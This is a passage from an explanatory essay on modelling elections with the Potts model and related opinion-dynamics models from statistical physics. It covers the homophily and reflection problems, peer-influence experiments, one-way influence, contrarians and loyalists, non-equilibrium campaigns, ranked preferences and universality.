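Models with and without influence between voters can both reproduce the margins, and in one case they give exactly the same distribution. If voters copy each other and a few zealots, with no reinforcement, the long-run distribution of vote shares in a large electorate is a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Independent voters produce the same curve if a party's popularity varies between districts according to that beta distribution, so data from a single election can't distinguish the two models, however many districts it covers.

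### Why friends vote alike

Data on individuals and their friends do not settle the matter, because people can vote alike without influencing each other, as the Supreme Court example showed. Friends may share circumstances, or they may have become friends because they were already similar, which sociologists call homophily.

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called a version of this difficulty the reflection problem. People's behaviour may depend on the average behaviour of their group, but that average also depends on them. The two therefore move together, like a person and their mirror image, and an observer who sees only the movements can't tell which causes the other.

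Suppose two towns differ in income, and one gives a candidate 10 points more than the other in a fairly even two-way race. By the amplification formula, this gap is the direct effect of income divided by 1 − J/2. The same gap therefore fits a direct effect of 10 points with J = 0, 5 points with J = 1, or 1 point with J = 1.8. The exact logit model is nonlinear, which in principle helps to separate these cases, but the answer then depends on the assumed distribution of random tastes.

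Panel data, which track the same people over time, can remove some of the ambiguity. If researchers record friendships before a campaign, they can check whether people later move towards their friends' earlier choices. Initial similarity alone can't explain such a change.

Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, can indirectly explain why one friend's change of vote follows another's. In 2011 the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that homophily and influence are generally impossible to separate in observational data if an unrecorded trait affects both friendships and behaviour. Suppose two friends met at church, and a candidate announces a plan to close religious schools. One follows the news closely and abandons the candidate immediately, while the other hears about the plan a month later and then does the same. A panel survey would appear to show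 one friend following the other, even if they never discussed politics.

### Measuring the coupling by experiment

Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers could study roommates whom a university paired at random, or give information to randomly chosen people and measure how their friends respond. The traits that friends share can't determine who received the information.

The revision rule gives the size of the effect such an experiment would need to detect. If a voter has four friends, two for each of two candidates, and one friend switches sides, the voter's chance of choosing the newly favoured candidate rises from 50% to 85% at the critical coupling of the square grid, K = 0.881. An effect that large would be easy to detect. If the voter instead has 100 equally influential contacts, evenly split, whose total pull is at the mean-field threshold of J = 2, one switch raises the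 chance by only 1 percentage point.

To measure a 1-point effect with a standard error of half a point, a study would need about 20,000 people in each group. But researchers can't make anybody switch their vote. If their message changes the vote of one friend in 20, the effect falls to 0.05 points, and the same relative precision requires about 8 million people per group. So an electorate could be at its critical point even if each link between voters is too weak for an ordinary experiment to detect.

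The best-known experiments concern turnout. In one that David Nickerson reported in 2008, canvassers visited two-voter households in Denver and Minneapolis and urged residents either to vote or, as a control, to recycle. About 60% of the increase in voting among those who answered the door passed to the other person in the household. If voting and abstaining are the two states of a Potts spin, an effect of 60 points from one contact requires a K of at least 1.39. This coupling is strong, but it applies to people who live together and can't be extended to a voter's other contacts.

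In a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, published in 2012, Robert Bond and colleagues also found that encouragement to vote spread almost entirely between close friends. This fits a few strong links per voter better than the many equal links of the mean-field model.

Neither experiment measured whether people chose the same candidate. Researchers could check turnout directly because American records show who voted. But the ballot is secret, so an experiment on candidate choice would usually have to rely on how people say they voted. If friends influence what people are willing to admit, even a randomised study could overestimate K.

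## Where candidates and voters differ from spins

Even a perfect measurement of K would not show whether the Potts model describes an electorate, because the model also assumes that all candidates are equally different from one another, influence is mutual, everybody wants to agree, votes have had time to settle, and a single label fully describes a voter's choice. Some of these assumptions can be dropped with little effect, but the model's main conclusions depend on others.

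### Parties that stand closer together

In the Potts model, a voter surrounded by leftists feels no more drawn to the centre than to the right. Suppose instead that agreement can be partial. Two people who back the same party score 1, a centrist and a supporter of either side score 0.5, and a leftist and a rightist score 0. If everyone hears everyone, the weights for a voter who reconsiders are

left: exp(J × (left's share + half of centre's share))

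centre: exp(J × (centre's share + half of left's share + half of right's share))

and the formula for the right mirrors the one for the left. At J = 1.5, starting from equal thirds, the weights are exp(0.75) = 2.12 for each side and exp(1) = 2.72 for the centre. The centre therefore gets 39% of the voters who reconsider, so an even split is not a solution. The shares settle at about 40% for the centre and 30% for each side.

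| J | Centre | Left and right, each | Leader if all candidates were equally different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | None |
| 1.5 | 40% | 30% | None |
| 3 | 52% | 24% | Any of the three, with 81% |
| 5 | 78% | 11% | Any of the three, with 98.5% |

The centre leads at every J above zero and its share grows smoothly with J, so it can lead without J passing a critical point. The centre can also hold a lasting plurality, which the mean-field Potts model rules out for identical candidates. The outcome still depends on history, but only at strong coupling, when J is above about 4.75 and the left or the right can also sustain a lead. At J = 5, the electorate could settle on the centre with 78% or on the left with 82%.

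Ferri, Díaz-Guilera and Palassini (2022), in *Equilibrium and dynamics of a three-state opinion model*, study a more general version in which agreement between two centrists can count for more or less than agreement between two partisans. If it counts for at least as much, neither side ever leads in the long run. If it counts for less, one side leads once the coupling is strong enough. This lead grows continuously from zero if agreement between centrists counts for less than about 64% as much as agreement between partisans, and appears in a jump if it counts for more than that. Even when agreement between centrists counts for nothing, their presence raises by half the coupling needed for one side to lead, because they add to the entropy of the undecided state. Nobody has measured the relative weight of the two kinds of agreement in an electorate, so we don't know whether the model would predict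 a jump there.

Political scientists usually handle ideological distance differently. In the Hotelling–Downs model, voters have fixed positions on a left–right line and choose the nearest party, and the parties move to win votes. Being close to both sides hurts the centre in this model. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the parties stand at 40, 50 and 60, the middle party gets only the 10% of voters between 45 and 55. In the example with partial agreement, the centre gained because supporters of both sides pulled their friends partway towards it. In the Hotelling–Downs model, voters don't influence each other, and the centre loses votes to a rival on each side.

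In *A computational model of spatial politics*, Campbell and Ackland (2026) model party competition using statistical physics, with votes in the role that energy plays in a magnet. A party tries a small change of policy and keeps it if it gains votes. If the change loses votes, the party keeps it with probability exp(−loss/T), where T is volatility. Two parties converge on the centre. With three parties on a line of evenly spread voters, the average distance from the centre is about five times as large as with two, because a party caught between the others wins few votes and moves outward.

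Campbell and Ackland also show that when voters' views on different issues are correlated, voters can form two camps even though the most common view on each issue is moderate. Two parties then both adopt the moderate position on each issue, but four parties move to the camps' positions. In the Potts model, changing the number of candidates affects only how voters divide, because the candidates have no policies to change.

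Campbell and Ackland say the main thing their model leaves out is change among voters. Cahill and Gottwald point out in *A Modified Hegselmann–Krause Model for Interacting Voters and Political Parties* that the Potts model leaves out change among parties, which it treats only as states that voters may support. In their own model, voters drift towards like-minded voters and nearby parties, while parties drift towards voters and keep their distance from each other. Loyal party bases can last a long time before everyone ends up at the same point, an outcome Cahill and Gottwald call unrealistic. Any resemblance between their model and real politics is therefore in the long transition before that point.

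Distance can also stop influence altogether, as it does between the leftists and rightists in Mobilia's model. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) concludes from a version without outside influences that consensus depends on the centrists, because the split between left and right becomes permanent if they run out. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) adds centrists who never change their minds, which makes a permanent split impossible because someone always remains who can influence both sides.

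On a left–right line, liking one party still means disliking the other. *Emergence, Evolution and Manipulation of Swing Voters in Presidential Election* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models each voter as rating two parties separately, each between 0 and 1. The difference between the ratings decides the vote, and voters whose ratings are nearly equal stay at home. Someone who rates both parties at 0.8 and someone who rates both at 0.2 therefore both stay at home, although they would respond to different campaigns.

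Liu and colleagues represent hostile campaigning as a force that pushes a voter's two ratings to add up to 1. The more antagonistic party gains at moderate levels of antagonism, but the less antagonistic one wins when both are extremely antagonistic. In their update formula, this force leaves the gap between the two ratings unchanged, so it can alter votes only by changing which people hold views close enough to the voter's to have any influence. The result therefore depends on the assumption that people ignore those who differ too much from them. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran the model on retweet networks from the 2020 US election, which record who repeats whom but not who changed their vote.

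Treating candidates as unordered labels is easiest to defend when there are only two. Partial agreement between them reduces the coupling from J to J × (1 − the partial score) but preserves the symmetry. Starnini and colleagues write that psychologists also use binary opinions, which often capture what matters about people's views on important topics. With three or more candidates, unordered labels are suitable only if every pair is about equally far apart. That may be true of candidates in a party primary, but it poorly describes a left, a centre and a right party.

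### Influence that runs one way

Influence between voters can be unequal. A newspaper columnist, for example, sways thousands of readers but is hardly influenced by any one of them. With unequal influence there is in general no energy function, and an example with two voters shows why. Suppose Anna and Ben choose between two candidates. Anna follows Ben with K = 1, so she matches him 73% of the time when she reconsiders. Ben follows Anna with K = 2, so he matches her 88% of the time when he reconsiders.

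Starting from agreement, they can go through all four patterns in two directions. In the first, Anna leaves and Ben follows, twice. If they take turns, the probability of these four steps is (0.27 × 0.88)², or about 0.056. In the second, Ben leaves and Anna follows, twice, with probability (0.12 × 0.73)², or about 0.0076. With an energy function, the two probabilities would be equal, because the ratio of each step's probability to that of its reverse would depend on the change in energy, and the changes add up to zero over a round trip. Here the first direction is 7.4 times as likely as the second.

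The model can still have an energy function when one group influences another unequally, as long as the two people in each pair influence each other equally. For example, a city can sway a village far more than the village sways the city simply because more people live in the city.

Where no single energy describes the whole system, physicists use the revision rule instead. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) describes the usual method, which gives each spin a "selfish" energy that counts only what that spin responds to. Voters can still follow the exponential rule, but their separate scores don't add up to one score for the electorate. The Potts formula for the probability of each pattern therefore no longer applies, and neither do the calculations of the critical coupling and the barrier heights that relied on it.

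The threshold itself often remains. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, extends the two-option model of Brock and Durlauf to groups that influence each other unequally, and gives a condition based on how strongly a disturbance returns to where it started. For two groups that respond only to each other, in the notation used here, an even race becomes unstable when

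√(J of A's response to B × J of B's response to A) > 2

Pulls of 8 and 0.5 are therefore equivalent to two pulls of 2. If B ignores A completely, the left side is zero and there is only one outcome, however strongly A follows B. For example, a columnist who is not influenced by readers can still move public opinion, but cannot take part in a self-reinforcing lead.

Volpe also finds that influence varies in practice, though the data come from schools, not elections. In a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to classrooms, boys and girls conformed much more to classmates of their own sex. In data on deworming treatment in Kenya, pupils also conformed more to pupils similar to themselves.

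On a grid, moderately unequal influence between neighbours changes little. In *Non-reciprocal interactions preserve the universality class of Potts model*, Saha and Mohanty (2024) simulated Potts spins that respond more strongly to neighbours on two sides than to those on the other two, with the favoured sides depending on the spin's current state. With three states, making the stronger pull about two and a half times the weaker one raised the average pull needed for order by only about 3%.

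When influence runs strictly one way, whether the model orders depends on the network. *Phase transitions in Ising models on directed networks* (Lipowski, Ferreira and colleagues, 2015) confirms earlier reports that a square grid with one-way links does not order at any positive temperature. Triangular and cubic grids with one-way links do order. Random networks with one-way links order only if people have enough contacts, almost twice as many as it takes to connect the network. One-way influence can also produce a jump instead of a continuous change, even in a two-candidate race. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* reports that the two-state model on a one-way small-world network changes continuously when there are few shortcuts and jumps when there are many.

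Some of these distinctions would be invisible in politics. *Phase Transitions on Fractals and Networks* (2007) reports that on scale-free networks with one-way links, a lead always disappears eventually, but at low temperature the time this takes grows as exp(constant/T) as the temperature T falls. A majority that is temporary in theory could therefore last longer than a voter's lifetime.

The largest change comes when one group follows another that wants to be different. *Dynamical phase transitions in the nonreciprocal Ising model* (Avni, Fruchart and colleagues, 2024) simulates two groups of spins in which A tends to copy B, B tends to oppose A, and members of each group tend to agree among themselves. If every spin influences every other, the theory allows an even split, a fixed lead, or endless oscillation. In the oscillating state, A catches up with B, B moves away, and A follows again.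 The oscillation survived on three-dimensional grids with up to 320 sites on a side, but defects destroyed it in two dimensions.

The earlier conclusion that a change of leader in a large electorate needs an outside cause may not hold here, because trendsetters and followers could change the leader regularly without one. A voting record that swings back and forth is therefore weak evidence that events caused the swings.

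Inequalities in influence seem to do less harm to the comparison when they are random than when they follow a pattern. Garcia Lorenzana, Martin and Avni (2025), in *Perturbative criteria for the relevance of nonreciprocity on phase transitions*, cite a magnet with random couplings in which random one-sided influence produces no oscillation, but one-sided influence between two populations does. *Equilibrium behavior in a nonequilibrium system* (2021) gives defenders of the mutual-influence assumption another example, a mixture of voter-model and Ising rules that violates detailed balance but behaves in some respects like a system that obeys it. Assuming mutual influence may therefore be harmless among friends whose small inequalities have no pattern, but it is harder to defend for an electorate with influential media, or with one community that defines itself against another.

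### Contrarians, loyalists and people who stay at home

Some voters don't want to agree with anyone. Pradhan, Sen and Malarz (2026), in *Extending the Biswas-Chatterjee-Sen model with anticonformists and inflexibles*, add two such types to the model of Biswas and colleagues, in which one party leads if people move away from each other's opinions with a probability p below 1/4. If a fraction c of people always move away, the threshold falls to

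p = (1 − 4c) / (4(1 − c))

The limit on p is 16.7% with one contrarian in ten voters and 6.3% with one in five. With one in four it is zero, and neither party can lead. The formula comes from counting all the moves away, whoever makes them. Their total share, c + (1 − c) × p, has to stay below 1/4 for a party to lead.

The one-quarter limit is specific to this rule and does not apply to voters in general. Suppose a fraction c of voters in the mean-field Potts model are contrarians, who avoid popular candidates as strongly as the rest seek them. An even race then becomes unstable when J × (1 − 2c) exceeds q. If a quarter of voters are contrarians, the coupling J required for instability doubles. If half are, no value of J can produce a lead from an even race.

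The balance of committed voters between the parties matters more than their number. In Pradhan and colleagues' model, the threshold stays at 1/4 when equal fractions of the two parties' supporters refuse to change. Any imbalance removes the transition, as a field does in a two-candidate Potts model. For example, neither party would normally lead when p is 0.3. But if one party's supporters refuse to change in 10% of cases, the equations give that party 43% and its rival 26%, with 31% supporting neither.

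The Potts model can include committed voters without losing its energy function, because people who never change their vote act on everyone else as an external field. If 2% of the electorate is permanently loyal to one candidate in an otherwise even three-way race at J = 2.5, that candidate gets about 43% of the vote and each rival gets about 29%. Without social influence, the candidate would get 34.7%. An even race is therefore the model's most fragile prediction, since parties rarely have exactly equal numbers of loyalists.

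Abstention is harder to include in the Potts model. Modellers can add it as one more state, but people would then stay at home because their friends do. In Campbell and Ackland's model, voters abstain because no party is close to their views. In Liu and colleagues' model, they abstain because they see little difference between the parties. A party can win back distant voters by moving closer to their views, but it would only give indifferent voters less reason to choose if it moved closer to its rival.

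Campbell and Ackland find that even two parties can move apart when voters far from them abstain, provided voters' views are spread widely enough. Across 85 countries, they found that those with lower average turnout tend to be more polarised (a correlation of −0.22). They call this strong support for the model, but turnout accounts for only about 5% of the variation in polarisation between countries, and they cite other researchers who argue that polarisation raises turnout.

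Abstention also changes what counts as a majority. If 40% of citizens back one candidate, 30% back another and 30% stay at home, the leader has a plurality of the electorate but 57% of the votes. A model fitted to votes cast would have a lead of 14 points, compared with 10 points among all citizens, who can influence each other whether or not they vote.

### Campaigns that end before voters settle

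The Potts probabilities describe the long run. Suppose voters reconsider once a week on average, a campaign lasts 26 weeks, and two candidates start at 51% and 49% with J = 2.2. In the long run the leader would have 75%, but a small gap grows by only about 10% per week at this coupling, so the leader has about 62% on election day. Calculating J from that result as if the votes had settled would give 2.04, which is 2% above the threshold, while the true J is 10% above it. An electorate can therefore look closer to its critical point than it is when the election comes before the votes settle.

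An electorate settles most slowly near the threshold. In an even two-way race, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 20 rounds at J = 1.9 and in 100 rounds at J = 1.98. Pradhan and colleagues find the same slowdown in their model, where the corresponding time is 75 rounds at p = 0.26, just past the threshold. An electorate near its critical point, where the physics is interesting, is therefore the least likely to reach equilibrium by election day.

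Conditions also change while voters are making up their minds. In Mobilia's model, where outside influences keep shifting, the time to reach a final state is roughly ln N divided by the strength of the influence, where N is the number of voters. For the 200 voters and strength of 0.1 used in the simulations, this gives about 53 rounds, compared with about 63 in the simulations themselves. For a million voters at the same strength, it gives 138 rounds, or over two and a half years if a round takes a week. News cycles are much shorter, so the voters would respond mostly to the average of many influences and not settle under any one of them.

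The alternative is to start from the current votes and apply the revision rule week by week, which requires an estimate of how often voters reconsider.

Equilibrium formulas work better for an established lead than for a race in which one candidate is just pulling ahead. At J = 2.2, a small disturbance to an established 75–25 lead fades in about six rounds, so the long-run formula can give a good value for the leader's share. Disturbances do not fade this quickly while a lead is still forming.

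### What a single choice leaves out

A Potts voter has a favourite and no second choice. Suppose 40% of voters prefer the left, then the centre, then the right, while 35% have the opposite order. The remaining 25% prefer the centre, made up of 17% whose second choice is the right and 8% whose second choice is the left. The left wins under plurality voting. In a runoff between the top two, the right wins by 52 to 48. The centre would beat the left 60–40 and the right 65–35 head to head. The Potts pattern, which includes only first choices, is 40%, 35% and 25% under all three methods.

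The energy function doesn't include the voting rule, so the model gives vote shares, and the winner has to be determined separately. In real elections, the rule can also affect the shares, because it changes voters' incentive to vote tactically.

Physicists can give each voter a full ranking of the candidates instead of a single state. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) uses an energy that counts, for every two voters, the pairs of candidates they rank in opposite orders. The paper studies a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the 18th century, that one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. If voters choose independently and at random among the six possible rankings of three candidates, a large electorate has an 8.8% chance of such a cycle.

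Influence makes cycles rarer. The critical coupling is 0.75 on the scale Koehler and Mossel use, and by their formula the chance of a cycle falls to 3.9% at a coupling of 0.5 and to zero at 0.75. Above the critical coupling, the chance of a cycle decreases exponentially with the number of voters. For couplings below the critical value, they prove a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Any rule that ranks each pair of candidates using only voters' preferences between those two keeps some chance of a cycle, however large the electorate, unless it comes close to following a single voter's ranking or to fixing one candidate's place at the top or bottom.

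Influence has to spread widely to eliminate cycles. If each voter talks to only one other person, Koehler and Mossel find no transition, and the chance of a cycle does not disappear at any finite coupling. Raffaelli and Marsili introduced the version in which everyone influences everyone in *A Statistical Mechanics Model for the Emergence of Consensus*. They find that an interacting population may reach consensus more easily with more alternatives. In the Potts model, more candidates raise the critical coupling, so the effect of adding candidates reverses once voters have consistent rankings. Raffaelli and Marsili also find that if individual voters may hold cyclical preferences, influence can make a consistent majority much less likely.

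A model that uses rankings as its states thus still has the phase transition, and it also gives results that apply directly to voting rules. But it needs more states, 6 for three candidates and 120 for five.

Neither version shows whether the majority is right. Condorcet also showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority in a large electorate is almost certainly right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance is over 99.9%. But if voters with the same private judgement also influence each other at J = 3, the wrong candidate can hold 90% of the vote indefinitely after starting with more than about 60%, perhaps because of an early rumour. That majority is larger than the 55% that independent voters would give the right candidate, so its size measures agreement and is not evidence of good judgement.

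### How far universality helps

Physicists defend models that leave out detail by appealing to universality. Near a continuous transition, groups of spins in the same state become so large that the behaviour of individual spins averages out. Systems then have the same critical exponents if they share a few features, mainly the number of dimensions and the symmetry between the states. Fluids and magnets, for example, share exponents although their molecules and atoms have little in common.

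In two opinion models, voters differ from spins but the magnet's exponents stay the same. In the model of Pradhan and colleagues, contrarians move the threshold, but the lead still grows as the square root of the distance from it, as in the two-candidate mean-field magnet. Saha and Mohanty find that unequal influence leaves the exponents of the two-state magnet unchanged on a square grid.

Models with the same exponent can still predict different vote shares. At 1% beyond the threshold, the gap between the two parties is 17 points in the mean-field magnet and 13 points in the model of Pradhan and colleagues without contrarians. In both, the gap grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, but with different multipliers. The multiplier and the position of the threshold depend on details that universality ignores, and a campaign manager would want to know both but would have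 little use for the exponent.

The universality argument doesn't apply to jumps. At a first-order transition, the groups of like-minded voters don't grow without limit, so the details never average out. Universality therefore can't support the mean-field model's most striking prediction for races with three or more candidates, which is that a majority appears suddenly. Some simulations produce a jump and others don't, even when they differ only in how dissenters choose.

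The comparison is less secure with more than two candidates, even when the transition is continuous. In Saha and Mohanty's simulations with three states, the exponent for the growth of the lead ranges from 0.111 to 0.160 as influence becomes more unequal. Their paper's title still refers to a preserved universality class because a curve relating two other measures of the fluctuations stays the same, but this is weaker agreement than shared exponents. The argument also requires symmetry among the candidates, which a centrist party or unequal numbers of loyalists breaks.

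In a broader defence, Starnini and colleagues argue that societies show regular patterns, such as the distribution of votes, that may come from simple interactions among many people. These patterns are worth explaining, but they are not critical exponents, and models in which voters do not influence each other can reproduce some of them. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) proposes a harder test, which is to fit several models to opinion data and compare their predictions. It notes that researchers rarely use prediction to test these models, and argues that a model that often predicts badly should not guide policy.

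To test universality itself, researchers would have to observe comparable electorates at several known distances from the threshold and see how the lead grows. To know those distances, they would need independent measurements of the coupling, which no one has yet obtained from an election.
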